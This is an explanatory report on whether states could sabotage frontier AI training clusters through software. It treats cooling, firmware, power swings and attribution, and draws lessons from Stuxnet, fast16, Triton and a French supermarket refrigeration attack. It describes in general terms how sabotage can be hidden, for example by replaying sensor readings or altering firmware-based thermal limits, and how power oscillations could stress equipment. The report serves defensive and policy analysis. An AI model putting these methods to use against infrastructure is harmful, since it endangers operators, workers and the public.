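# Cyberattacks on Frontier AI Training Infrastructure: Deterrence and Attribution

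## What is a frontier AI training cluster, and what counts as sabotaging one?

A training cluster is a set of thousands of AI chips, joined by fast networks, that engineers run as one machine to train a single model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Training the largest models, called frontier models, takes weeks on thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, according to *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for surviving hardware failures. A handful of companies run clusters of this size, and most of the known clusters are in the United States. This concentration raises the national security question of whether a rival state could quietly disable or slow such a cluster through software, and what might stop it.

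### From the chip to the power supply

The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Manufacturers mount several in a server and stack the servers in a rack. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard rack that holds 72 GPUs and stands a little over two meters tall. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as one in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air.

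Networks connect the racks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper mostly from Meta, describes a cluster too big for one building, so its network spans several neighboring ones. A signal between GPUs in different buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the engineers keep the most delay-sensitive traffic inside a single building.

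Power comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one data center in Amazon's Project Rainier list 238 emergency generators. But backup capacity at the largest sites increasingly falls well below peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, here the pumps, chillers and switchgear. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat and the servers have to slow down or shut off. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that attacks on power and cooling controls can take a data center out of service. But they leave that subject to a separate effort and analyze only servers, storage and networks.

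Firmware is low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware. A server's GPUs, network cards and storage controllers all have it. It runs beneath the operating system, so it can survive when staff reinstall that system or replace a disk. Each server board also carries a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the server remotely. The controller has its own network connection and works whether or not the main operating system does. It reads temperatures, power draw and fan speeds, and it can install new firmware. Operators need this access because they can't manage thousands of servers in person, but an intruder who gained it would have the same control. Guo and Tomlinson count tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data center.

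### Why one fault stops every chip

No single chip can hold a frontier model or its training data, so engineers divide both among the GPUs. In each training step, every GPU processes its share of the data and computes gradients, which indicate how far and in which direction to move each parameter. The GPUs then exchange the gradients, add them up and apply the same update. In the Meta cluster, a step takes about 20 seconds.

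The sum needs a contribution from every participant, so one dead GPU holds up all the others, and one slow GPU slows the whole cluster. GPUs also usually work in groups that share one copy of the model. *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for making very large runs more robust, notes that the failure of a single server typically interrupts its whole group.

Operators recover from failures by restarting the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training that includes the state of the update procedure and the run's place in the dataset. The traditional remedy for a failed GPU is to stop the whole run, swap in a spare and return every chip to the last checkpoint. On about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues lost only 3 to 5 percent of their time this way. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of work in every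 18, or 44 percent. This calculation omits the time spent repeating the steps since the last checkpoint, which would lower the figure further.

One way to limit stalls from chip failures is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its replica restarts while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, and the researchers estimated that 80 percent of the time went to useful training. The test was run only once because clusters of that size are rarely available.

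Because the chips work in lockstep, a small fault has a large effect, but a system that can tolerate a breakdown every 18 minutes can also tolerate one caused by a saboteur. In the Meta design, the GPUs save a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, so a crash of the entire cluster would set training back about half an hour, plus the time to restart. To delay the operator by weeks, an attacker would need to cause faults repeatedly or break equipment faster than the operator could replace it. An attacker could instead corrupt the calculation itself without anyone noticing. Checkpoints saved after that would contain the corruption, so restoring one would not remove it.

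### How large the sites are

In June 2026 the trade publication Help Net Security circulated some widely repeated power figures in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The article gave about 751 megawatts of "direct power" for Project Rainier, the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It gave about 295 megawatts for Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, and 30 to 250 kilowatts for racks of AI chips. The article reported on a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*.

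Clancy and Naugle took the two site figures from Epoch AI's public database and the rack figures from other papers. Their supplement adds that training racks usually draw 100 kilowatts or more. The meaning of "direct power" is slightly unclear. It could be IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, or total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that the database at that time recorded total facility power, typically about 1.3 times IT power. Epoch AI's entry for Abilene on March 24, 2026 shows 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 in total, for exactly the computing capacity that the study lists. So the study's 295 megawatts for Abilene almost certainly describe the whole facility. If so, Clancy and Naugle count some overhead twice when they multiply the site figures by 1.14 to allow for cooling and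 other losses, which gives 336 megawatts for Abilene and 856 for Rainier.

The sites have outgrown those numbers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026, updated November 6) estimates 1,037 megawatts of IT power alone at New Carlisle and 824 at Abilene, while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Abilene is an investment of about $31 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

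All of these figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its November ranking lists Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, but its main database page lists the site at 1,246, which would make it the largest in the world. A site is also not the same as a training cluster, because one site can host many separate jobs and one job can span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together.

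A state could easily find a training cluster to target. The chillers are too big to hide, and Epoch AI identifies sites from commercial satellite images and public permits. But the images don't show which company is using the chips on a given day, or for what. That information matters much more to an attacker trying to sabotage a particular training run than to one launching a missile at the site.

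### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage here means deliberately damaging, slowing or corrupting equipment or a computation. It does not include theft, which is the concern of much writing on the security of AI data centers. New America, a US think tank, introduces its report on data center security mainly with the danger that intruders will extract a model, its parameters or its training data. Unlike a thief, who wants a copy and has no reason to disturb the original, a saboteur wants to deprive the owner of its use and may never need to take anything out of the building. This difference affects the choice of defenses. Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the rate at which data can flow in and out of a high-security site. A cap on outgoing data would hinder someone stealing very large files but would do little against someone trying to stop the cooling pumps.

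Sabotage can damage equipment or corrupt a computation. Damaged equipment must be repaired or replaced, so the severity of the harm depends on spare parts and delivery times. A corrupted computation can produce a faulty model even when every machine still works. Hardware sometimes corrupts computations by accident, because many defective chips pass factory tests and can then produce wrong results without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

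Poisoned training data is a borderline case because the cluster still computes correctly. It seems reasonable to call the poisoning sabotage when its purpose is to ruin the training run. Clancy and Naugle mention poisoned data and compromised chip supplies as ways to degrade a rival's AI, but leave both out of their current model.

An attack can also be covert or overt. In a covert attack, the attacker tries to make the damage look like an accident or go unnoticed. The standard example is Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In an overt attack, the attacker doesn't try to hide the sabotage. Clancy and Naugle recount that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost service, and the cause was clear. Iran later threatened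 a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat.

An attack can be anonymous without being covert. One that wipes every server in a building overnight is overt, because the owner knows at once that someone did it, but the owner may have no idea who.

### Attribution, deterrence and the motive for delay

Attribution means deciding, with stated confidence, who carried out or ordered an attack. It may identify only the computer that sent the commands, or also the people who operated it and the government that employed them. The confidence required depends on how the attribution will be used. For example, a government might privately warn a rival based on evidence it would not want to defend in public. Help Net Security writes that cyber operations and similar methods "leave less evidence of who acted" than physical strikes. This is plausible, but it appears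 to be the outlet's own interpretation of the study, and the claim needs better support than a passing remark.

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, such as sanctions or a counterattack. It works only if the attacker believes the victim would identify them and follow through. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so it can discourage even attackers who could never be identified. Meta's scheme for continuing training through hardware failures is a modest example of denial, although the engineers built it to save machine time.

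Clancy and Naugle use an analogy with air power to explain why a state might want to delay someone else's training run. A country with a few aircraft of the latest generation can outmatch one with a larger but older fleet. If AI becomes an instrument of national power in the same way, they argue, a country can improve its relative position by building up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, or by degrading a rival's. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, with no numerical simulation. It shows that the motive is coherent but not how strong it is, and they concede that its basic assumptions are open to serious debate.

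In their supplement, 13 notable models from 2025 with known training times had a median of 1,572 hours, or about 65 days. A month's setback would be nearly half a typical run, which might matter a great deal if two rivals were a few months apart but hardly at all if they were years apart. The setback would also be temporary, because the victim would keep its staff and most of its chips, and it would have a grievance against the attacker. Some strategists nevertheless think the threat of such setbacks could be useful. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would restrain one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

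How seriously to take the threat of sabotage depends on a series of questions, each of which depends on the one before. Can software do lasting harm to a training cluster, beyond the half hour lost when a run restarts from a checkpoint? If it can, would the operator notice the sabotage, or blame another batch of bad chips? An operator who notices still has to work out who was responsible, and a state has little reason to fear retaliation unless it expects to be identified. Where the threat of retaliation fails, protection depends on how well the operator can isolate the hardware and verify everything that goes into it.

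## What have covert software attacks on equipment and engineering achieved before?

Most of the evidence on what covert sabotage can achieve comes from two malware programs aimed at nuclear programs. Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz from about 2007 to 2010. Fast16 dates from about 2005, but researchers first described it publicly in April 2026. It falsified the results of engineering simulations, probably also in Iran.

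### How Stuxnet wore out centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a rotor at very high speed. Iran's first model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) uses the attack code and Iranian television footage of the plant to work out how the attackers exploited this weakness. Iran ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and had built a protection system that kept a cascade running when individual machines failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. If that made the gas pressure rise, exhaust valves let out the excess.

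The early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran this protection system, which had let Iran keep using unreliable centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room and to the plant's own control program. While the loop played, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. The pressure put extra stress on the rotors, but the screens looked normal and no alarm went off.

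In 2009 the attackers switched to the simpler method of changing the rotors' speed. About once a month, the new version either drove the rotors a third faster than normal for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can crack it.

Langner found that only the early attack showed operators recorded readings, though many accounts, including *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), say this also happened while the rotors changed speed. The later code, which changed the rotor speed, suspended the plant's control program, so a display that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last speed it received. This was enough to hide the change because rotor speed normally stays constant. It was also riskier, because Langner thinks experienced engineers would have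 found the suspended program sooner or later, and that staff without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down.

### Why the attackers avoided mass destruction

The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. The code tracked the condition of the machines closely, apparently so that it could stop before that happened. The later version left the protection system working, even though the attackers already had code that could disable it.

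According to Langner, the attackers chose gradual damage partly to keep the operation secret. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed together, engineers examining them would have found the cause fairly easily, and the operation would have been over. Gradual damage looked like more of the trouble Iran already had with the IR-1.

Destroying the centrifuges en masse also wouldn't have gained the attackers much time. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, and it could build them faster than they broke. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the program back by two years, and he doubts that destroying every running centrifuge would have delayed it any longer. He points out that an earthquake in 1981 destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges without stopping Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons.

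The slow approach also undermined the engineers' confidence. Aanonsen, drawing on the journalist David Sanger's reporting, writes that the plant's managers blamed the damage on human error.

### How much Stuxnet achieved

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) produced the best-known estimate of the damage in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that tracks nuclear programs. They inferred from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The worst trouble was in one section of the plant, where Iran had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by February 2010.

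Even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, it only added about as many failures over a few months as Natanz could have had in a year of normal operation. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year, which would be nearly 870 at a plant of that size.

It is also uncertain whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran's then-president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor-control equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and they considered a batch of badly made centrifuges another possible cause. Langner adds that nobody has published how many controllers the code infected.

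Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, the period of the heaviest losses, and then held steady for months. But Iran had to feed in more gas to get the same output, which may mean that the centrifuges were working inefficiently. So the attack may have kept production lower than it would otherwise have been, even though production never fell.

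Skeptics put more weight on the rising output. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggested that the 2009 version may even have helped Iran. Barzashka argued, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, that Iran became more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, while the rest of the world assumed the program was in trouble and left it to progress quietly. She conceded that the program might have grown faster without the attack, but insisted there was "no setback during that period." These statements are hard to reconcile, because a program that grows more slowly than it otherwise would has lost time.

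Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, also doubted that the operation had changed much. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, quotes him as saying Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. It adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth shows that Stuxnet did not cripple enrichment, but not how large the stockpile would have been without it. The evidence is consistent with a delay of some months in part of the plant. Langner's estimate of two years is possible, but it rests on one analyst's judgment.

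Barzashka's point about timing seems stronger than her claim that Iran benefited overall. In a passage Firstpost quotes, she argues that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already been making weapons-grade uranium. Iran was not close to that in 2009 or 2010, so it could tolerate the delay.

According to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, in Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, Stuxnet was meant to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013, but nobody has shown that Stuxnet contributed to it. The delay did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Aanonsen notes that Israel and the United States attacked Natanz by conventional means in June 2025.

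### How fast16 falsified calculations

Stuxnet damaged machines and used false readings to hide it. fast16 is the closer precedent for corrupting a training run because its damage consisted of false numbers.

*fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, gave the first public description of malware that altered certain engineering programs as a computer loaded them, inserting arithmetic that changed their results. SentinelOne named three candidates for the intended target, all programs for demanding physical calculations such as crash tests and water flow. It thought the errors might slow research, or even cause failures in something engineers had designed using the results.

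In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two targets of the Fast16 malware, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives. Once the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains under the shock of an imploding bomb, the malware lowered output values such as pressure. Car crash simulations on the same computer would presumably have given correct results.

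Albright, whose institute advised Symantec, told Zero Day that the aim was probably to make engineers think their bomb designs were failing. They might then have changed their calculations or added explosives to fix a problem that did not exist. He expects this would have wasted time and damaged morale, but he doubts the false numbers would have reached a real device. He is confident the target was Iran, although he can't rule out North Korea or Syria.

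Symantec is less sure how the deception worked. In its own test, the tampering made the simulated material compress more than it should have. The company leaves open whether the engineers saw good designs fail, bad designs succeed, or odd results. It also thinks an expert might have noticed the tampering, because fast16 changed some values without changing others that depend on them. Albright thinks a reduction of 1 to 5 percent would have escaped notice. Symantec lists much larger reductions, some to a hundredth of the true value, but the error would have been a few percent just past the threshold and reached those levels only at the far end of a sliding scale.

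No one has established what fast16 achieved. The victims have never described the attack, and US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes a smaller effort continued, mainly through simulations. If he is right, fast16 attacked one of the few ways the Iranians still had to test their designs, but their effort may have been too small for a delay to matter much.

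Fast16 could tamper with up to ten builds of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for one older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed strange results and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the engineers noticed the effects of the sabotage but blamed the software.

Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the local network, so repeating a suspicious calculation on a second computer on the same network would probably have given the same wrong answer. SentinelOne points out that a check on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. The malware also would not spread to machines that had any of 18 common security products, which helped it stay hidden. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017, and almost no antivirus engine flagged it over the following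 years. Working out who made fast16 and Stuxnet has also taken years.

A saboteur of a training run would have some advantages that fast16's makers did not. A physicist can compare a simulated explosion with theory and experiment, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model's parameters should be. Developers might therefore mistake moderate damage for the result of a disappointing training recipe.

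On the other hand, fast16's makers knew which numbers mattered and when to change them. At 20 seconds a step, a 65-day training run has about 280,000 steps, and each builds on the parameters from the previous one. A small error might disappear during training, or it might grow until the run visibly failed. The attacker would need to know beforehand which would happen, and fast16 is little help in predicting it.

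### Lessons from Aurora, Ukraine and Triton

Segal notes in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* that engineers had produced physical effects with computer code under controlled conditions before Stuxnet was discovered. The best-known example is the Aurora test of 2007, in which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. The test showed that an attacker can break heavy machinery using only its ordinary controls. The researchers had chosen the machine and had free access to it, so the test is much weaker evidence of how hard a real attack would be.

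The attacks on Ukraine's power grid show the difference between switching equipment off and destroying it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and a second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv. Staff restored service within about six hours the first time and about an hour the second, largely by operating equipment by hand. A similar attack that left a training cluster's equipment intact would delay the operator by little more than the length of the outage.

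The Triton malware shows how easily a complicated attack can lead to its own discovery. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety system, which shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They couldn't tamper with it reliably enough to stay hidden. Their code caused a fault, the safety controllers stopped the plant, and the investigation uncovered the intrusion.

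### What a covert attack on a training cluster would require

Breaking into a computer system takes few resources, but a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that causing physical effects through one is far harder. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattack is harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally think. He also argues that cyber capabilities give strong states a slight additional advantage over weak ones. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet against a much weaker country, but a state attacking an American training cluster would probably be weaker than the United States or at best its equal.

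Both operations depended on detailed knowledge of the target. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers apparently knew what motor-control equipment the plant used. According to Albright and colleagues, even the IAEA did not know this. Fast16's makers knew which versions of the software the engineers were running.

A training cluster should be easier to study, because its servers are commercial products. Langner makes this argument about power plants, where an engineer who understands the control system at one site can apply most of that knowledge at another site that uses the same product. An attacker could buy the same type of server as the victim and take it apart. The cooling, the power supply and the company's own training software would still differ from site to site, so the attacker would need inside information about those.

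The comparison favors the defender most on preparation. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for the operation in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States early in 2006, but did not get the code into Natanz until the fall of 2007. Langner thinks the tests must have used a working copy of a cascade with real uranium gas. An attacker could test code on a rack of AI servers for far less money, but would struggle to rehearse the effect on a full cluster, which even Meta's engineers could use for only one test.

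The target would also change while the attackers prepared. Langner notes that Iran altered the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the overpressure attack useless. AI companies change their equipment faster. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow about fivefold in two years, roughly the time between the registration of Stuxnet's first domains and its arrival at Natanz. Fast16 shows that attackers can keep up with software updates, but they would need a continuing source of information inside the target.

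A training cluster may be easier to get into than Natanz. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and Langner concludes that contractors carried Stuxnet in on laptops and USB sticks. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed the code in 2007. A training cluster also needs contractors, and technicians constantly install replacement parts that someone may have tampered with. Replacing a part can also remove malicious code stored on it.

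Extensive monitoring of a training cluster does not guarantee that its operator will detect an attack. Natanz had so many sensors that Langner compares the centrifuge hall to an intensive care unit, but they did not expose the early attack because their readings passed through controllers that the attackers had taken over. An intruder who controlled a training cluster's management controllers might likewise be able to falsify the readings they report. But the operator can also measure how long each training step takes and how well the model is learning. The attacker would have to keep those measurements looking normal too, and any independent clock would still reveal a slowdown.

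Restraint is probably the hardest requirement to combine with a useful result. A few extra failures would be easy to hide in a cluster that already fails every 18 minutes. But an attack that ran about once a month, as Stuxnet's speed attack did, would strike only twice during a 65-day training run. More frequent attacks would delay the victim more, but they would also give its engineers more evidence. Aanonsen cites the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues more generally that cyberattackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Maschmeyer later added secrecy to the list.

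The security scholar Jason Healey replies that attackers can hit many systems at once and that repeated operations can add up. Standard equipment would help them hit many systems, since code that worked on one server might work on thousands. But if thousands of servers failed in the same way, the operator could investigate the pattern. An attacker willing to be noticed could avoid much of this difficulty, since Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

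## Could a software attack disable the equipment of a training cluster?

An attacker who accepts that the victim will notice still has to get past the automatic protections that operators install against ordinary breakdowns. Most of these protections switch something off, which often delays the operator by only hours. To cause a delay of months, the attacker has to break something that is hard to replace.

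The nearest thing to an official analysis of these threats is the draft that Guo and Tomlinson wrote for NIST in July 2026. It divides an AI data center into four zones (computing, storage, outside access and management) and discusses server firmware, management controllers and accelerators at some length. It excludes power and cooling, so it doesn't cover transformers, generators or chillers, which are probably the slowest parts to replace.

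### Cooling

Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 30 kilograms of water. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. It takes about 4.19 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, so if the loop stops getting rid of its heat, the water warms by

120 ÷ (30 × 4.19) ≈ 0.95 °C per second.

Water that starts at 40 °C would reach 70 °C in a little over half a minute.

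How fast the chips heat up depends on what has failed. The metal in the rack absorbs some heat and slows the rise a little. But if the pump stops, the water touching the chips no longer mixes with the rest, and the chips heat up much faster than the calculation suggests. If the pumps keep running and only the chillers outside fail, the heat spreads through all the water in the building. At a 100-megawatt site with 1,000 tonnes of water in its pipes and tanks, the water would warm by only about 1.4 °C a minute, which might give the staff time to react.

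Nobody can react to a failure at the rack in half a minute, so the protection there has to be automatic. Accelerators slow down as they approach a temperature limit to give off less heat, and they switch off if they get hotter still. If this protection works, the run stops abruptly and the operator restarts it from a checkpoint after fixing the cooling.

Whether a thermal cut-out works during an attack depends on how it is built. If a temperature sensor connects directly to a switch, the switch will act whatever the software does. If firmware has to read the sensor and compare the reading with a limit, an attacker who can change the firmware or the limit can disable the protection. The Triton intruders reached a plant's safety controllers, so attackers may be able to reach a cluster's protection systems too. Only a test on a real rack, with the software protections disabled, would show how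 many chips survive a loss of cooling.

### The attack on French supermarket refrigeration

On the night of October 11 to 12, 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and made the equipment heat instead of cool by starting the defrost function, which normally warms a unit briefly to melt the ice. Retailers said the attack hit at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, more than 100 Coopérative U outlets and several E. Leclerc stores, according to *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report published by Khaleej Times. Later estimates of the total range from about 350 to 700 stores. Some units reached 50 °C, according to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*, and prosecutors said the attack had caused fires at some sites.

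The attack doesn't seem to have required much skill. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, told AFP that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that the head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed refrigerators that their owners had left exposed to the internet with weak passwords. A security engineer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* thought a 15-year-old could have done it.

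Even after the publicity, a security company found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems still reachable online in the week before November 2. Around that date, a second wave of attacks hit supermarkets in at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, but Super Biznes' *Twierdzą, że to oni podgrzali sklepowe zamrażarki* (2026) reports that the Danish authorities considered it too early to confirm the claim.

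A training cluster differs from a supermarket in ways that mostly favor the defender. Frozen food spoils if nobody notices the heat for a few hours. One store manager told Le Monde that the attack probably started at about 11 p.m. and that his store found out only at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver saw the flooded stock room. A large data center has staff on duty through the night, and its chips can shut themselves down. *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that some French shops still saved part of their stock, in some cases because their managers had received alerts.

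But two features of the attack would also apply to a data center. Once the hackers had control, they did the damage with an ordinary function of the refrigeration machinery, so they didn't need to break into the machinery itself or find a hidden fault in it. The repairs also took much longer than the attack. According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, technicians had to inspect and restore the systems site by site.

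A safety system can also add to the damage. The stock room flooded because the heat set off the sprinklers. In a building full of electrical equipment, sprinkler water might do more lasting harm than the heat.

### Power swings in normal training

When a training cluster loses its power supply, batteries keep the servers running for a short time. If the generators can't take over, the servers shut down until the supply returns, which stops the training run but doesn't necessarily damage anything. The greater danger is that electrical stress will break a transformer or another part that takes a long time to replace.

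Training strains the power supply even without an attack. The GPUs compute in lockstep, so they all draw near full power while they calculate and drop almost to idle while they exchange gradients. For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the drop is about 80 percent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for new power equipment. Across a large cluster, the swings can add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts.

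Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia used measurements from a real training job to describe the problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). They explain that the frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Generator shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and the effects of repeated pushes at one of those frequencies build up. If a training job's power swings stayed close enough to a generator shaft's natural frequency for long enough, the vibration could fatigue or even break the shaft.

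The closest real-world example in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) is a 2019 incident in which a malfunctioning power plant in Florida caused oscillations in the grid. The source was about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations continued until operators took the plant out of service. They caused no serious disruption, but the paper points out that a large training job could produce a bigger swing. It also warns that faster oscillations put heat and electrical stress on transformers and power electronics within the training site.

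Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. Software can give GPUs filler work whenever their power use drops, which slowed training by less than 5 percent in their tests but wastes energy. Nvidia's newer chips can keep their power use above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, this increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The third remedy is energy storage in each rack that charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute. It wastes little energy but costs more and takes up space.

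The engineers recommend combining rack storage with one of the other methods and adding a monitoring system that detects dangerous rhythms, slows the GPUs, and disconnects equipment if slowing them isn't enough. At least one remedy already works at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother completely removed the training pulses on a cluster that spanned a whole region. The hardware proposed in *EasyRider* would spread a change that takes milliseconds over thirty seconds or more.

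Engineers developed these remedies for normal operation, but they would also weaken deliberate power swings. How much they would help depends on whether the attacker can turn them off. The filler work and the minimum power level are software settings. Rack storage acts on the current directly, so it would probably be harder to disable remotely, although its controller also runs software. If the smoothing failed and the monitoring system then disconnected the equipment, the operator would lose hours of training but not its transformers.

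### Could a customer cause worse swings on purpose?

Guo and Tomlinson mention that a customer in a shared data center might attack the others through power or heat. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), from Zhejiang University, studies one version of this in detail. In its scenario, the attacker rents GPUs in the normal way and doesn't break into anything. The attacker's programs make the power use of many GPUs rise and fall together, much faster than in ordinary training, which distorts the current the site draws from its supply.

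The main result is a figure for total harmonic distortion. Alternating current should follow a smooth wave, and total harmonic distortion is the strength of faster ripples, called harmonics, as a percentage of that wave. The researchers simulated a 1-megawatt site where the attacker controlled 1,000 GPUs and local sources such as solar panels supplied 90 percent of the power. Distortion reached 46.8 percent. When local sources supplied only 10 percent, it was 19.6 percent, still above the 13 percent in an international guideline. In the case with the most solar power, the local supply also became unstable, with oscillations that grew instead of dying away.

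Ji and colleagues argue that the ripples would heat the power equipment by about an extra 17.8 percent, which would make it age faster. They also argue that the higher current could shut down the servers by tripping protective relays, which cut off a circuit when it carries too much current.

The case for tripped relays looks weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says that at 46.8 percent distortion, nearly half of the current does no useful work and turns into heat. But the ripples and the main wave combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total current is √(1 + 0.468²) ≈ 1.10 times the main wave, an increase of only about 10 percent. In the paper's example, a relay trips in about two seconds when the current doubles. Most of that increase would have to come from the GPUs drawing more power overall.

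The researchers also tested the idea on real equipment, using six GPUs in three workstations on a very small test network of about 8 kilowatts. The workstations' power supplies absorbed much of the fast ripple before it reached the rest of the circuit, but the backup battery unit turned some of the disturbance into slower ripples. The variation in the unit's internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the recommended limit. The effect is real, but neither the simulation nor the bench test shows that it would disable a frontier training cluster.

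There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The headline figure assumes the worst case, in which all 1,000 GPUs switch at the same time. A 1-megawatt site could power only about eight of the 120-kilowatt racks in the cooling example, and the New Carlisle site is about a thousand times larger. A site that gets most of its power from the grid or from gas turbines should behave more like the simulation with little solar power. Where one company uses an entire cluster for its own training run, there are no outside customers, so an attacker would first have to get into the company's training software.

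In the paper's most dramatic result, a disturbance equal to 2 percent of the total load on a simulated European transmission grid caused a chain of failures that cut off 81 percent of the load. But any one AI site uses far less than 2 percent of the continent's electricity.

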